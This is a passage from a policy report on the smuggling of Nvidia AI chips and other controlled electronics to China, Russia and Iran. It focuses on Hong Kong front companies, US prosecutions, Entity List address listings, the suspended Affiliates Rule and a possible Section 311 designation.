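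Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 a Houston judge postponed the trial and withdrew an order for prosecutors to hand over White House communications about China policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

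### Cases with no known Hong Kong company

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, to buy Nvidia chips for China. Janford was nominally a property business but, according to prosecutors, never completed a property deal. According to Fortune, the scheme sent 400 A100s through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. American agents stopped two further attempts, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

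No Hong Kong company is known to have had a role in that route. Ho is an American citizen born in Hong Kong, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, but his birthplace doesn't show where the business was. The best place to look for a Hong Kong link is the payments. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and "China" there could include Hong Kong bank accounts.

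The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, along with Steven Chang, the former head of its Taiwan business, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. They accuse the three of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. A company in Southeast Asia acted as the buyer and, according to Dennis, forwarded servers worth $510 million to China.

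That company had a harder job than a Hong Kong trader who buys microcontrollers, because Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. In August 2025 they recorded 2,107. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummy machines because the real ones had already gone to China. They also allege false documents and convoluted shipping routes, according to the official announcement reproduced by MCAC, a Maryland centre that shares intelligence among police forces, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

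Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers, according to the indictment. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. A shell company with a rented address on Bonham Strand could not have attempted such a deception, because it would have had no room for 2,000 servers, whether real or fake.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026, Reuters). EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement covers four counts and requires him to testify if asked. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

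Another case from March 2026 involves a planned route through Thailand. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names the defendants as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. They allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company through the order mentioned earlier, for 750 servers at about $170 million. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, describes one of the three as a Hong Kong citizen, but no Hong Kong company is known to have been involved.

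In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia parts to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Dennis identifies him as Greg Lui and the company as Earthmade Computer, and says the servers went through Kuala Lumpur on their way from Los Angeles to China. Dennis also reports $176 million in wire payments. Hong Kong companies may have sent some of that money, as they did in the ALX case.

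In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". According to EconoTimes, they allege that 74 of the servers reached China. Hong Kong has no known role in this case either.

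| Case | Route | Hong Kong company's known role | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | US to Singapore and Malaysia, allegedly for China | Payers, unnamed | Complaint |
| Janford Realtor | US to Thailand and Malaysia, then China | None | Charges |
| Hao Global, first order | US to Singapore, then Hong Kong | None; the city was a delivery point | Guilty pleas |
| Hao Global, second order | Supposedly to Thailand; stopped in Atlanta | Fortune Global was the customer and paid the deposit | Guilty pleas |
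| Gong and Yuan | US to Canada, then probably China; other chips stopped in the US | Customer and, on one bill of lading, consignee | Charges; both plead not guilty |
| Super Micro servers | US to Southeast Asia, then China | None | Sun's guilty plea; charges against Liaw and Chang |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Planned from US to Thailand, then China | None | Charges |
| Earthmade Computer | US to Malaysia, then China | None | Charges |
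| Keelung case | Taiwan to China | None | Taiwanese indictment |

### Shipments that end in Hong Kong

*Covert Compute*, a study by C4ADS (2026), identifies 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The study combines Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company ownership records.

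The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly more than the price of one server in the Thailand case. C4ADS's summary gives one total for Hong Kong and the mainland, so it does not show Hong Kong's share. The summary does show that some sellers in the region sent restricted chips to Hong Kong, but not that they preferred it to Shenzhen or Shanghai.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records, found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. One route began with Nvidia's Singapore branch, which supplied A100s to Vietnam by way of Taiwan. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent batches of eight and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. All Eyes on Wagner traces the route to Suzhou Etron Technologies, on the mainland.

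C4ADS may have counted some of the same shipments, since both groups used export records from the region for overlapping years. The two studies' figures should therefore not be added together.

Elb International, the Hong Kong company, appears in these records as the consignee. Smugglers have most reason to hide a Hong Kong buyer when the chips leave the United States, because an American supplier or official is checking the order. Vietnamese customs has no duty to ask for an American licence, so a Hong Kong name on the Vietnamese papers is unlikely to stop the cargo, though the re-export still breaks American law if the seller has no licence. Once the chips are in a third country, a Hong Kong trader can receive them almost as openly as it receives microcontrollers.

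American prosecutors are likely to miss such sales because the seller and buyer are both in Asia and the chips may never have been in the United States. In an earlier investigation, C4ADS and the New York Times also identified a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan with restricted Nvidia chips. The company had exported similar hardware too.

Trade records also have gaps. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed any cargo declared as "adapters". The $13.4 million in chips that it traced would equal about 600 H100s at Hsu's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS's sample is less than a thousandth of that central estimate, which is far too small to show which routes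 carry the most chips.

### Resale and seizures inside Hong Kong

The Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200s were widely available on China's black market, and that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached the country in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. This is good evidence of a resale market in China, but it does not show how much of the stock came from Hong Kong traders.

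C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the buyers got them through companies without the usual credentials. Small purchases like these would suit a trader who can get a few chips at a time, as Elb did from Vietnam.

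Hong Kong has plenty of companies that could start smuggling chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who has studied chip smuggling, told The Wire China that many smugglers seem to be opportunists who may run a legitimate trading company and then discover that GPUs are very profitable. His description would fit a Hong Kong electronics trader, although he was speaking about smuggling in general.

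The trade in ordinary chips is much better documented, because Russian import records list the Hong Kong sellers. No comparable records link Hong Kong resellers of accelerators to their mainland customers.

Hong Kong Customs' seizures do not provide the missing information. The record haul of integrated circuits that Lo described may not have included any accelerators, since avoiding tariffs was reason enough to smuggle other chips. American agents made the known seizures in the Houston and Tampa cases.

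The importer of Hsu's first shipment would probably also have needed a Hong Kong licence for the 60 boards, if it declared them truthfully. The H100 has the same 64-bit speed as the H200, so a working set of eight exceeds the threshold in Hong Kong's control list. However, Hsu and his associates falsified shipping papers, and a false description can get goods past Hong Kong's licensing system as well as the American one.

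The newest chips could be easier to bring through Hong Kong, because B300 servers are below the city's speed threshold. If the Keelung defendants had sent their 130 servers that way, customs officers might have had weaker grounds to stop them than they had with Hsu's H100s.

### Hong Kong beside Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia looks like the main base of the accelerator trade, with Hong Kong as an additional stop. In five of the six American cases, the shipments went through Southeast Asia or were meant to. In the sixth, the Texas case, Hsu used Singapore for one order and a supposed Thai customer for another.

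Hong Kong's known part is also smaller than Malaysia's in dollar terms. Dennis adds up the diverted goods and payments in four cases and gets about $974 million. The Texas case accounts for $160 million of that, or 16%, and the order for which Fortune Global paid the deposit was about 6%. The total mixes measures, since it counts payments for Janford and goods for the other three, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap with Malaysia.

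Southeast Asia also receives more of the chips that are not smuggled. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in the whole of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose ownership C4ADS examined for possible Chinese ties, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments in C4ADS's data.

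Most of Malaysia's imports may be lawful. Malaysian data-centre operators told The Economist that they follow American rules, and a mainland customer can use chips in Malaysia without smuggling them. But a diverted server is much easier to explain in a country that imports thousands for its own data centres. Front companies are easier to notice in Hong Kong, which has fewer legitimate buyers because they need licences too.

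The prosecutions could understate Hong Kong's role. American investigators can visit a warehouse in New Jersey and get records from an American bank, but they need help to do the same in Hong Kong. So they are more likely to find the American exporter than the Hong Kong trader who placed the order through a chain of intermediaries. Payments described as coming from "China" may also have come from accounts in Hong Kong.

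Politics may also have affected the sample. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, 2026) reports insiders' claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and department investigators turned to the FBI. If so, the published cases are only some of those that investigators wanted to bring, and it is unclear whether the missing ones involved Hong Kong more or less often.

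If every case involved a hidden payer in Hong Kong, the city would be the trade's main financial base, but still not the place where smugglers disguise the chips' destination. The Russian and Iranian networks could replace a blacklisted Hong Kong company with another, but a smuggler who loses a Malaysian buyer with a plausible data centre needs a much more elaborate replacement.

The November 2026 rule removes some of Southeast Asia's advantage without giving Hong Kong a new one. Smugglers may turn to other countries or to false American customers, as in Hsu's first order, which Lenovo thought was a domestic sale. A Hong Kong company could pay for such an order as easily as for one addressed to Kuala Lumpur.

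## How often Hong Kong addresses appear on US lists, and what listing them achieves

The two main BIS blacklists, the Entity List and the Unverified List, have no separate heading for Hong Kong. When BIS stopped treating the city as a separate destination in December 2020, it merged Hong Kong's entries alphabetically into China's. Counting the Hong Kong parties now requires checking the addresses in every China entry.

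### Counting by address

Company names are a poor guide to which companies have Hong Kong addresses. In November 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) tightened the terms of 42 existing China entries for companies it thought likely to supply Russia's arms industry. Of the first 27 in alphabetical order, 18 have at least one Hong Kong address, but only one of those 18, Ace Electronics (HK), has the city in its name. Two of the nine without a Hong Kong address have "Hong Kong" or "HK" in an alias.

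A count of companies will differ from a count of addresses, because one company can have many addresses and several companies can share one. Allchips, which BIS listed in August 2024, has sixteen aliases and eight addresses, two of them in Hong Kong. Analog Technology shares a room in Yau Tong with C & I Semiconductor and another in Kwun Tong with Onstar Electronics, and all three companies are on the list.

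Since June 2024, BIS has also listed some Hong Kong addresses without naming any company. The table covers the four rules that listed such addresses. A named company counts as a Hong Kong company if its name, listed address or other records place it there. Companies with neutral names are easy to miss, so the totals are minimums.

| Rule took effect | All China entries added | Bare Hong Kong addresses | Named Hong Kong companies | Hong Kong share |
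|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 12 | 8 | At least 1 | At least 75% |
| 27 August 2024 | 42 | 3 | At least 15 | At least 43% |
| 1 November 2024 | 11 | 4 | At least 3 | At least 64% |
| 8 October 2025 | 19 | 3 | At least 3 | At least 32% |
| Total | 84 | 18 | At least 22 | At least 48% |

Hong Kong's share of the whole China list is probably lower, because these four rules dealt largely with supplies to Russia and Iran, in which Hong Kong traders are prominent. BIS issued other rules in the same period, some aimed at mainland chip and computer makers.

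The December 2020 rule is the natural baseline for measuring growth because it was the last to treat the Hong Kong entries as a group. A fair comparison would count companies with a Hong Kong address in both years and exclude entries that list only an address, a category that did not exist in 2020.

The three American lists should be counted separately. Arttronix, the supplier to Iran, is on both the Entity List and the Treasury's SDN list, so adding their totals would count it twice. Companies on the Unverified List should not be counted as proven or suspected smugglers.

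### What the lists leave out

A high count shows that American officials have found many suspect companies in Hong Kong and acted against them, but not how many chips those companies divert. An entry for a trader that sent Russia a few thousand dollars' worth of parts looks much the same as one for a trader that sent millions of dollars' worth. Woeroon, one of the largest suppliers in the Russian customs records, was not on any government's list when campaigners published its figures in 2026.

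The number of new entries also depends on American policy towards China. In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a short analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Between October 2025 and 26 June 2026 it made no additions. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce at Busan in October, and the Commerce Department paused export control actions that affected China.

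The Treasury continued to sanction Hong Kong companies during 2026 over Iranian arms purchases, including EC Mojo Technology in September. These additions to the SDN list suggest that the problem persisted, though someone who looked only at the Entity List would conclude that it had disappeared that year.

BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November 2026 with seven in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert AI chips, but did not say that they had done so. None of the seven is listed under China, where a Hong Kong company would be. The named buyer in the accelerator prosecutions is also usually in Southeast Asia.

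A listing can come long after sellers have stopped dealing with a company. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. BIS listed the company 17 months later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts some buyers without publicly naming them. By June 2024 it had told more than 130 American distributors about extra limits on shipments to known suppliers of Russia, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024). Some of those suppliers may never have appeared on a public list.

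### Listing an address without a name

Before June 2024, BIS could list a shell company only by name, so a replacement company at the same rented address would not match the list. BIS had told suppliers to treat a shared address as a warning sign, but a shared address did not automatically mean they needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) allowed the agency to add an address that presents a "high risk of diversion" to the Entity List without naming anyone there. BIS listed eight Hong Kong addresses under this rule. It linked them to significant transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia, and said it had verified that many entities there were engaged in activities that risked violating the Export Administration Regulations. The risks included ties to parties already on the Entity List or the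 Unverified List.

BIS published no threshold for this criterion, either for the number of suspect companies at an address or for their share of its tenants. The published criterion therefore does not distinguish an address with 20 suspects among 25 tenants from one with 20 among 2,000.

The bare addresses carry lighter restrictions than many of the named companies. The table compares the addresses with the companies that BIS lists as buyers for Russia's arms industry.

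| | Named Russian procurement company | Bare address |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence to buy | The company, under any of its names | Everyone who uses the address, except parties with their own entry there |
| Goods covered | Everything under the EAR, which for these companies includes more foreign-made goods | Goods on the Commerce Control List, plus certain goods in the residual EAR99 class |
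| Treatment of applications | BIS refuses them | BIS presumes it will refuse them |

The second row still covers most chips that a Hong Kong front company would want. Class 3A991 is on the Commerce Control List, and the additional EAR99 goods include integrated circuits. A microcontroller that could otherwise go to an unlisted Hong Kong trader without a licence therefore needs one if the trader uses a listed address. The change matters less for AI accelerators, which already need a licence anywhere in the city.

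A supplier has to check the addresses of the purchaser, the intermediate and ultimate consignees, and the end-user. If the invented Trader A rented one of the eight rooms, the distributor in Taiwan would need a licence for the $100,000 order and would almost certainly not get one. Trader A could still buy without a licence if it rented the room next door.

Trader B only pays, so it fills none of the four roles and its address would not trigger the requirement by itself. Trader C's address would not help the distributor either, because Trader C appears only in the later sale to Moscow.

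A weaker duty applies if a customer shares an address with a listed company but the address is not itself listed. The supplier must then check that the customer is not the listed company under another name and is not acting for it. The supplier can ship without a licence if it is satisfied on both points.

### The eighteen addresses

BIS used the new power three more times, and every bare address it has listed under China is in Hong Kong.

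| Date | Entries | Districts | Linked trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 01–08 | Mong Kok (5), Wan Chai (2), Tsim Sha Tsui (1) | Russia |
| August 2024 | 09–11 | Sheung Wan (2), Admiralty (1) | Russia |
| November 2024 | 12–15 | Wan Chai (3), Mong Kok (1) | Russia |
| October 2025 | 16–18 | Mong Kok (2), Yuen Long (1) | Iran |

In August the Bureau of Industry and Security listed two new addresses in Sheung Wan and one in Turkey. One of the Sheung Wan addresses is Office 704 at 135 Bonham Strand, where Krolik and Mozur traced chip sales to Russia. The other is the seventh floor of 111 Bonham Strand, which Piraclinos, Skytop and Gustave used.

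The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) extended the listing of addresses to Iranian procurement. It linked the last three addresses to the buying network of Emily Liu, whom the Treasury had earlier sanctioned for supporting Shiraz Electronics Industries, an Iranian military electronics company.

Five of the 18 entries are in one building, Ho King Commercial Centre in Mong Kok. Chipgoo, the trader that sent hundreds of small parcels to St Petersburg, also has an office in the building, but on a floor that BIS has not listed. BIS listed individual rooms instead of the whole building, which spares the other tenants but lets a front company move to an unlisted room at the same address.

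The 18 entries may cover fewer than 18 places. Addresses 07 and 08 are "Room 1318-19" and "Room 1318-20" at Hollywood Plaza, and addresses 17 and 18 are rooms 1605A and 1605 at Ho King. BIS may have listed these variants because companies write the same address in different ways.

### Pressure on the firms that rent addresses

BIS chose to list addresses partly to put pressure on company service providers. It had avoided listing the providers themselves because their names seldom appear on export papers, so a supplier might not know that a customer used one. The customer's address does appear on those papers, and a provider whose address is listed can no longer offer it to clients who want to buy most American chips.

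The rule gives these firms a commercial reason to screen clients but no duty to do so, although BIS says in its announcement that it "requires enhanced client screening." The reason is strongest for a provider with many electronics traders as clients. A provider that mostly serves holding companies and consultants would lose little, since those clients do not buy controlled goods.

The threat is also small for the industry as a whole, because Hong Kong has 7,412 licensed providers, or about 412 for every listed address. A provider can rent another room, and its clients can change their registered office. Listing an address may hurt honest tenants more than shell companies, because an established firm with printed stationery and regular customers has more to change when it moves.

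BIS did not expect listing the first eight addresses to produce any extra licence applications. This suggests it expected suppliers to turn away customers at these addresses rather than apply for licences to serve them. An innocent tenant would then lose its supply of American goods without anyone having examined its business.

Such a tenant can ask for an entry to be removed or changed, but a committee of officials from several departments must approve the request unanimously. The committee needs only a majority vote to add an entry. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, and a small trader would probably find it cheaper to move.

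A large company can get listings removed faster. In October 2025 BIS listed Arrow China Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), saying they had facilitated purchases of American parts later found in drones used by Iran's allies. A month later it removed the mainland company and six of the Hong Kong company's aliases, according to the Federal Register (2025). The companies had supplied information about their relationships and promised better export checks. Arrow's Hong Kong company stayed on the list with seven addresses, several of them in warehouses beside the container port.

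### Screening problems

American exporters raised practical objections within a week of the first eight listings. Mark Renfeld, an export compliance manager at Hewlett Packard, told a BIS advisory committee that some compliance staff rely on customers' names to find matches with the lists. He said staff would have to check every order by hand until his company had new software. Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* also reports that another company did not always collect a customer's address at the point of sale.

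Renfeld wanted to know whether more addresses would follow, because that would determine whether the software was worth buying. Hillary Hess, who ran the BIS division responsible for the rules, said it was hard to tell, but she did not expect these listings to be the last because shell companies had been a problem since she arrived 36 years earlier. BIS listed three more Hong Kong addresses that August.

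Software for matching addresses has to cope with different spellings, even in the official lists. One room in Ho King Commercial Centre appears twice in the November 2024 rule:

- As Address 13, it is "Room 1005, 10/F, Ho King Commercial Center, 2-16 Fayuen St".
- In the entry for Check IC Solution, it is "2-16 Fa Yuen Street, Ho King Commercial Building, 10th Floor, Room 1005".

A program that matches exact text would treat these as two places. It would do worse with Address 12, because the Federal Register's online text has a date in the middle of the building's name. Looser matching would catch such variants but would also flag innocent companies in neighbouring rooms.

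Heinichen and Dulberg wrote *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List* for ERAI, a trade body that helps the electronics industry avoid bad suppliers and buyers. They advise electronics companies to ask a Hong Kong buyer for its registration papers, then check the address against both the Companies Registry and the Entity List. They also recommend getting a signed statement of the goods' intended use, even for EAR99 parts.

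These checks would stop a buyer that openly uses a listed room, but not Trader A if its registered address were genuine and unlisted, because it is willing to sign a false statement about air conditioners. Prosecutors might still be able to use that statement afterwards, as they used the false end-user form in the Marchenko case.

### Whether the flow slowed

The figures most favourable to American enforcement come from an unnamed Commerce Department official, who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 for a report carried by The Standard. The official said shipments of high-priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell by 28% between January and May, and those through mainland China by 19%. The official credited several factors, including aggressive enforcement and talks with the makers of parts found on the battlefield.

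The address listings cannot have caused this decline, since BIS announced the first of them on 12 June. The report does not state the period of comparison, so the 28% could be a fall from the same months of 2023 or a fall during the five months. The official would not release the full data, which came from a source on Russian imports.

Other explanations are plausible. Hong Kong's largest banks were refusing Russian payments that year, and traders may have routed goods through other countries or declared them under different customs codes. The drop was larger in Hong Kong than on the mainland, which would fit the banking explanation because the city's banks depend heavily on dollars, but this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

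The official still called China the government's "number one concern". Even after a 28% fall, almost three-quarters of the earlier trade would have continued.

There is little evidence about the listed addresses themselves. Office 704 was already empty in June 2024, two months before BIS listed it, and the Treasury's sanctions had given its tenants another reason to leave.

The seventh floor of 111 Bonham Strand is a better test. BIS listed it on 27 August 2024, but Gustave, which had registered there, still sold Taiwanese processors to Russia in November. Gustave might have bought the processors before the listing, changed its address, used a supplier that did not check the address, or bought goods outside the EAR. One sale is not enough to show whether other tenants found it harder to buy.

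A fuller study would compare the companies registered at each listed address before and after BIS acted. It would also need to track the companies that left, since a front company could have closed or moved to another provider.

### Replacement

BIS listed the 18 addresses over 16 months, or about one every 27 days. Founders registered about 535 companies a day in 2025, or some 14,000 every 27 days. Nearly all of these companies presumably had nothing to do with smuggling, but if one in a thousand were a front, there would be 14 new fronts for each address listed. Many companies can share one address, so BIS could in principle keep up, but only if the new fronts used the same addresses as the old ones.

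An existing company can also change its name. Koren and Spicher describe Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company took apparently unrelated names in 2022 and 2024, and BIS changed the listing each time. So a listing can follow a company through several names, as long as someone keeps watching the company.

The Iranian oil trade shows replacement on a larger scale. The Treasury first sanctioned Triliance Petrochemical, a Hong Kong broker of Iranian oil products, in January 2020. It eventually sanctioned 31 Hong Kong companies in the Triliance network over ten rounds. The network evidently kept finding companies to trade through after the early rounds, but some of the 31 may have existed from the start and been identified later, so they may not all be replacements.

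Oil is bulky and its buyers pay large sums, so investigators can follow ships and bank transfers. A parcel of microcontrollers is harder to trace, so a replacement company in the chip trade may last longer before anyone notices it. StateWatch found that most of the newer Hong Kong suppliers to Russia were not under sanctions, which is consistent with this.

A listing can still hinder an owner who replaces the listed company with a new one. The new company needs a bank account, and its suppliers may ask more questions because it has no trading history. The owner may also lose stock or money held in the old company's name. Public evidence does not show how large these burdens are, but the fees for forming a company are only a small part of them.

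### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to cover companies related to listed parties without naming each one. It said the old approach could help listed parties evade the rules by creating new foreign companies. BIS often had to issue further rules just to add affiliates of companies it had already listed.

The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30% of a Hong Kong trader and another owned 25%, the trader would be subject to the restrictions even though it was not listed itself. If its owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

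Suppliers had to find out who owned their foreign customers. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes this as an "affirmative responsibility" backed by strict liability, so a supplier could break the rule without knowing who owned a customer. A supplier that could not establish ownership had to resolve the doubt or obtain a licence. A significant minority stake did not trigger the restrictions by itself, but according to the law firm Dorsey (2025), BIS expected extra checks then.

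Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered about 20,000 additional companies in China. It had been in force for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, following the Busan truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

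If the rule returned, it would work best against a listed company that openly owns subsidiaries. Many front companies have no such parent. In the invented example, the Moscow plant is Trader A's customer and need not own any of it. A local businessman who fills orders for a commission could own all of Trader A, and the ownership test would not apply.

The test also covers subsidiaries but not sister companies. If an unlisted person owns two trading companies and BIS lists one, the rule does not cover the other, because its owner is not on the list and the listed company holds none of its shares. Li Jianwang's move from Arttronix to ETS illustrates the problem.

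Nominees are a further obstacle. The rule concerns real ownership, so supplying a covered company would still be unlawful if a nominee held its shares. A distributor in Taiwan has reason to be careful because liability is strict, but it cannot inspect the company's significant controllers register to find the real owner. It may therefore refuse small Hong Kong customers in general, including honest ones.

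An address listing can catch unrelated companies in the same room, while an ownership test can catch subsidiaries in different cities. A newly formed front with a nominee owner and an unlisted address would escape both.

### A money laundering designation

Some American critics of Hong Kong's government want the Treasury to go beyond listing individual companies and designate the city itself a "primary money laundering concern". Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury make this finding about a country or territory, a bank, or a type of transaction. The Treasury can then require American banks to keep extra records or identify the people behind certain accounts. Its strongest measure is to restrict or forbid the accounts that foreign banks use to make dollar payments.

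The argument for designating a bank is that banks are harder to replace than front companies. A trader can disappear after one order, but its replacement still needs a bank that will send, for example, $100,000 to the distributor. Hong Kong's banks also have more reason than its government to respect American sanctions. Pressure on the banks could also affect companies that broker AI accelerators without bringing chips into the city.

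The main objection to severe restrictions is that they could harm lawful business in one of the world's largest trading centres, including by disrupting payments for thousands of honest importers. Smugglers might also switch to Chinese currency or to banks elsewhere. The Hong Kong government can also point to its favourable assessment by the Financial Action Task Force.

That assessment answers only part of the complaint, because a bank can follow local money laundering rules and still handle a payment for goods that are legal in Hong Kong but illegal to re-export under American law. Washington would be using a financial power partly to enforce its export controls.

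The Treasury has used Section 311 against Iran and North Korea, which had far smaller financial ties to the United States than Hong Kong has. A closer precedent for a limited measure is Banco Delta Asia in neighbouring Macau. In 2005 the Treasury proposed cutting off that one bank over its North Korean business, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money before any ban took effect.

The proposal for Hong Kong has not been adopted. The Treasury could choose a milder version, such as requiring extra reporting on payments by newly formed electronics traders, or act against a single bank with a record of serving them. Either would harm ordinary trade less than a finding against the whole city, but officials would again have to identify the right companies or bank.
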